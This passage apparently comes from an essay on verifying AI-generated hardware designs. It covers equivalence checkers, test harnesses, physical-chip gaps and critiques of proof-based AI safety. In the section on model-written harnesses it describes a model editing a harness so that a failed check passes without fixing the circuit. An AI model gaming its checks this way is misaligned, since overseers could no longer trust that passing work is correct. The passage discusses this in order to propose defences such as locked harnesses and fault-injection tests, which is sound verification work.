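A more thorough solution is to prove the whole checker correct, including its translation step. Pardalos and colleagues were exploring this. Researchers had already proved other design tools correct, including Vericert, which turns C into hardware, and Lutsig, which turns Verilog into gates. Pardalos and colleagues knew of only one such effort for equivalence checkers, which was limited to very simple circuits without memory. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, which should make a verified checker easier to build, though people would still have to define what Verilog and SystemC mean.

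### Harnesses written by the model

A correct checker can still check the wrong property, because the harness that connects the design to the reference also sets the assumptions and determines when to compare the outputs. In FormalRTL, GPT-5 wrote the harnesses as well as the circuits. This weakens the case for accepting a circuit that passes, because the harness is effectively part of the specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to control.

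A harness for the comparators could contain this assertion:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  $rose(done) |-> equal == (guess == code));
```

If an assertion requires the right answer whenever `done` changes from 0 to 1, a circuit that never finishes also satisfies it. The proof is then vacuous, because `done` never rises. A vacuity check would detect this, and a further assertion that `done` must rise within four cycles would prevent it.

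Other mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose the harness sets `code` to 0000 and lets only the guess vary. The checker then covers 10,000 of the 100 million combinations of guess and code. A faulty circuit that ignores the stored code and compares every guess with 0000 would pass. The vacuity check would pass too, because the comparison does finish.

A model that misunderstands how the code reaches the comparator could make matching mistakes in the circuit and the harness. If it is allowed to edit the harness after a failed check, it could also make the check pass without fixing the circuit. Having a different model write the harness helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and most of the models that failed the ReLU task made the same one.

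For simple designs, a script can generate the harness from the list of inputs and outputs, and the engineer can then lock the file, much as proof benchmarks protect their contracts. Where the harness needs judgement, an engineer can review its assumptions and test it on faulty designs. For example, testing it on a comparator that ignores the stored code would expose the mistake above, because the check would pass when it should fail. Such tests cover only the faults that somebody thinks to plant. But a harness is often much shorter than the circuit, so a person has a reasonable chance of reviewing it well.

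### From RTL to a physical chip

RTL describes ideal registers that keep their values until the next clock tick. It leaves out voltage, heat, ageing, radiation and manufacturing defects. Chip companies deal with many of these separately, by analyzing signal delays, following the factory's design rules and testing the finished chips.

Even a correct RTL proof can miss a change that matters on the physical chip. Radiation can flip a stored bit, so a designer may keep three copies of each bit and use the majority value. In the ideal model, bits never flip and the copies never differ, so a circuit with one copy gives the same outputs as a circuit with three. If a language model removes two copies to save area, an equivalence checker will accept the change, although the chip has lost its protection. To catch this, the engineer has to extend the checker's model so that a stored bit can flip at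 any time.

Attackers can also exploit the physical device. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have broken into formally verified systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that adds a hidden component to a chip. They propose sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys, but list proofs about physical devices among the unsolved problems.

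### Criticism of proof as a safety guarantee

The main published criticism concerns proofs about the world outside the computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that some proposals, such as proofs about the effects of DNA, need far more scientific knowledge than anyone has. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

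A commenter on Ammann's post objects that supporters use closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, then use the dangers of powerful AI to argue that the guarantees are necessary. The commenter also finds it odd to plan to monitor a system after deployment if a proof has already guaranteed its safety.

Ammann answers that a model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could happen. It may also include some things that can't. Engineers already reason about signal delays in this way. A circuit that works with the longest delay the factory allows also works on any chip whose signals arrive sooner, provided they don't arrive too soon. Monitoring then serves to detect conditions the model left out, such as a chip that runs too hot. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions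 about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

Ammann agrees that the approach suits well-understood domains but not chatbots. Digital circuits are a favourable case. In another comment on the post, Omohundro points out that the semiconductor industry's design rules already give strong guarantees that chips behave as intended. The critics' doubts about modelling biology or human behaviour therefore matter little for a proof that a multiplier returns the right product. They matter more for a claim that an attacker cannot extract a secret from a chip, because the model then has to include everything the attacker can measure or do.
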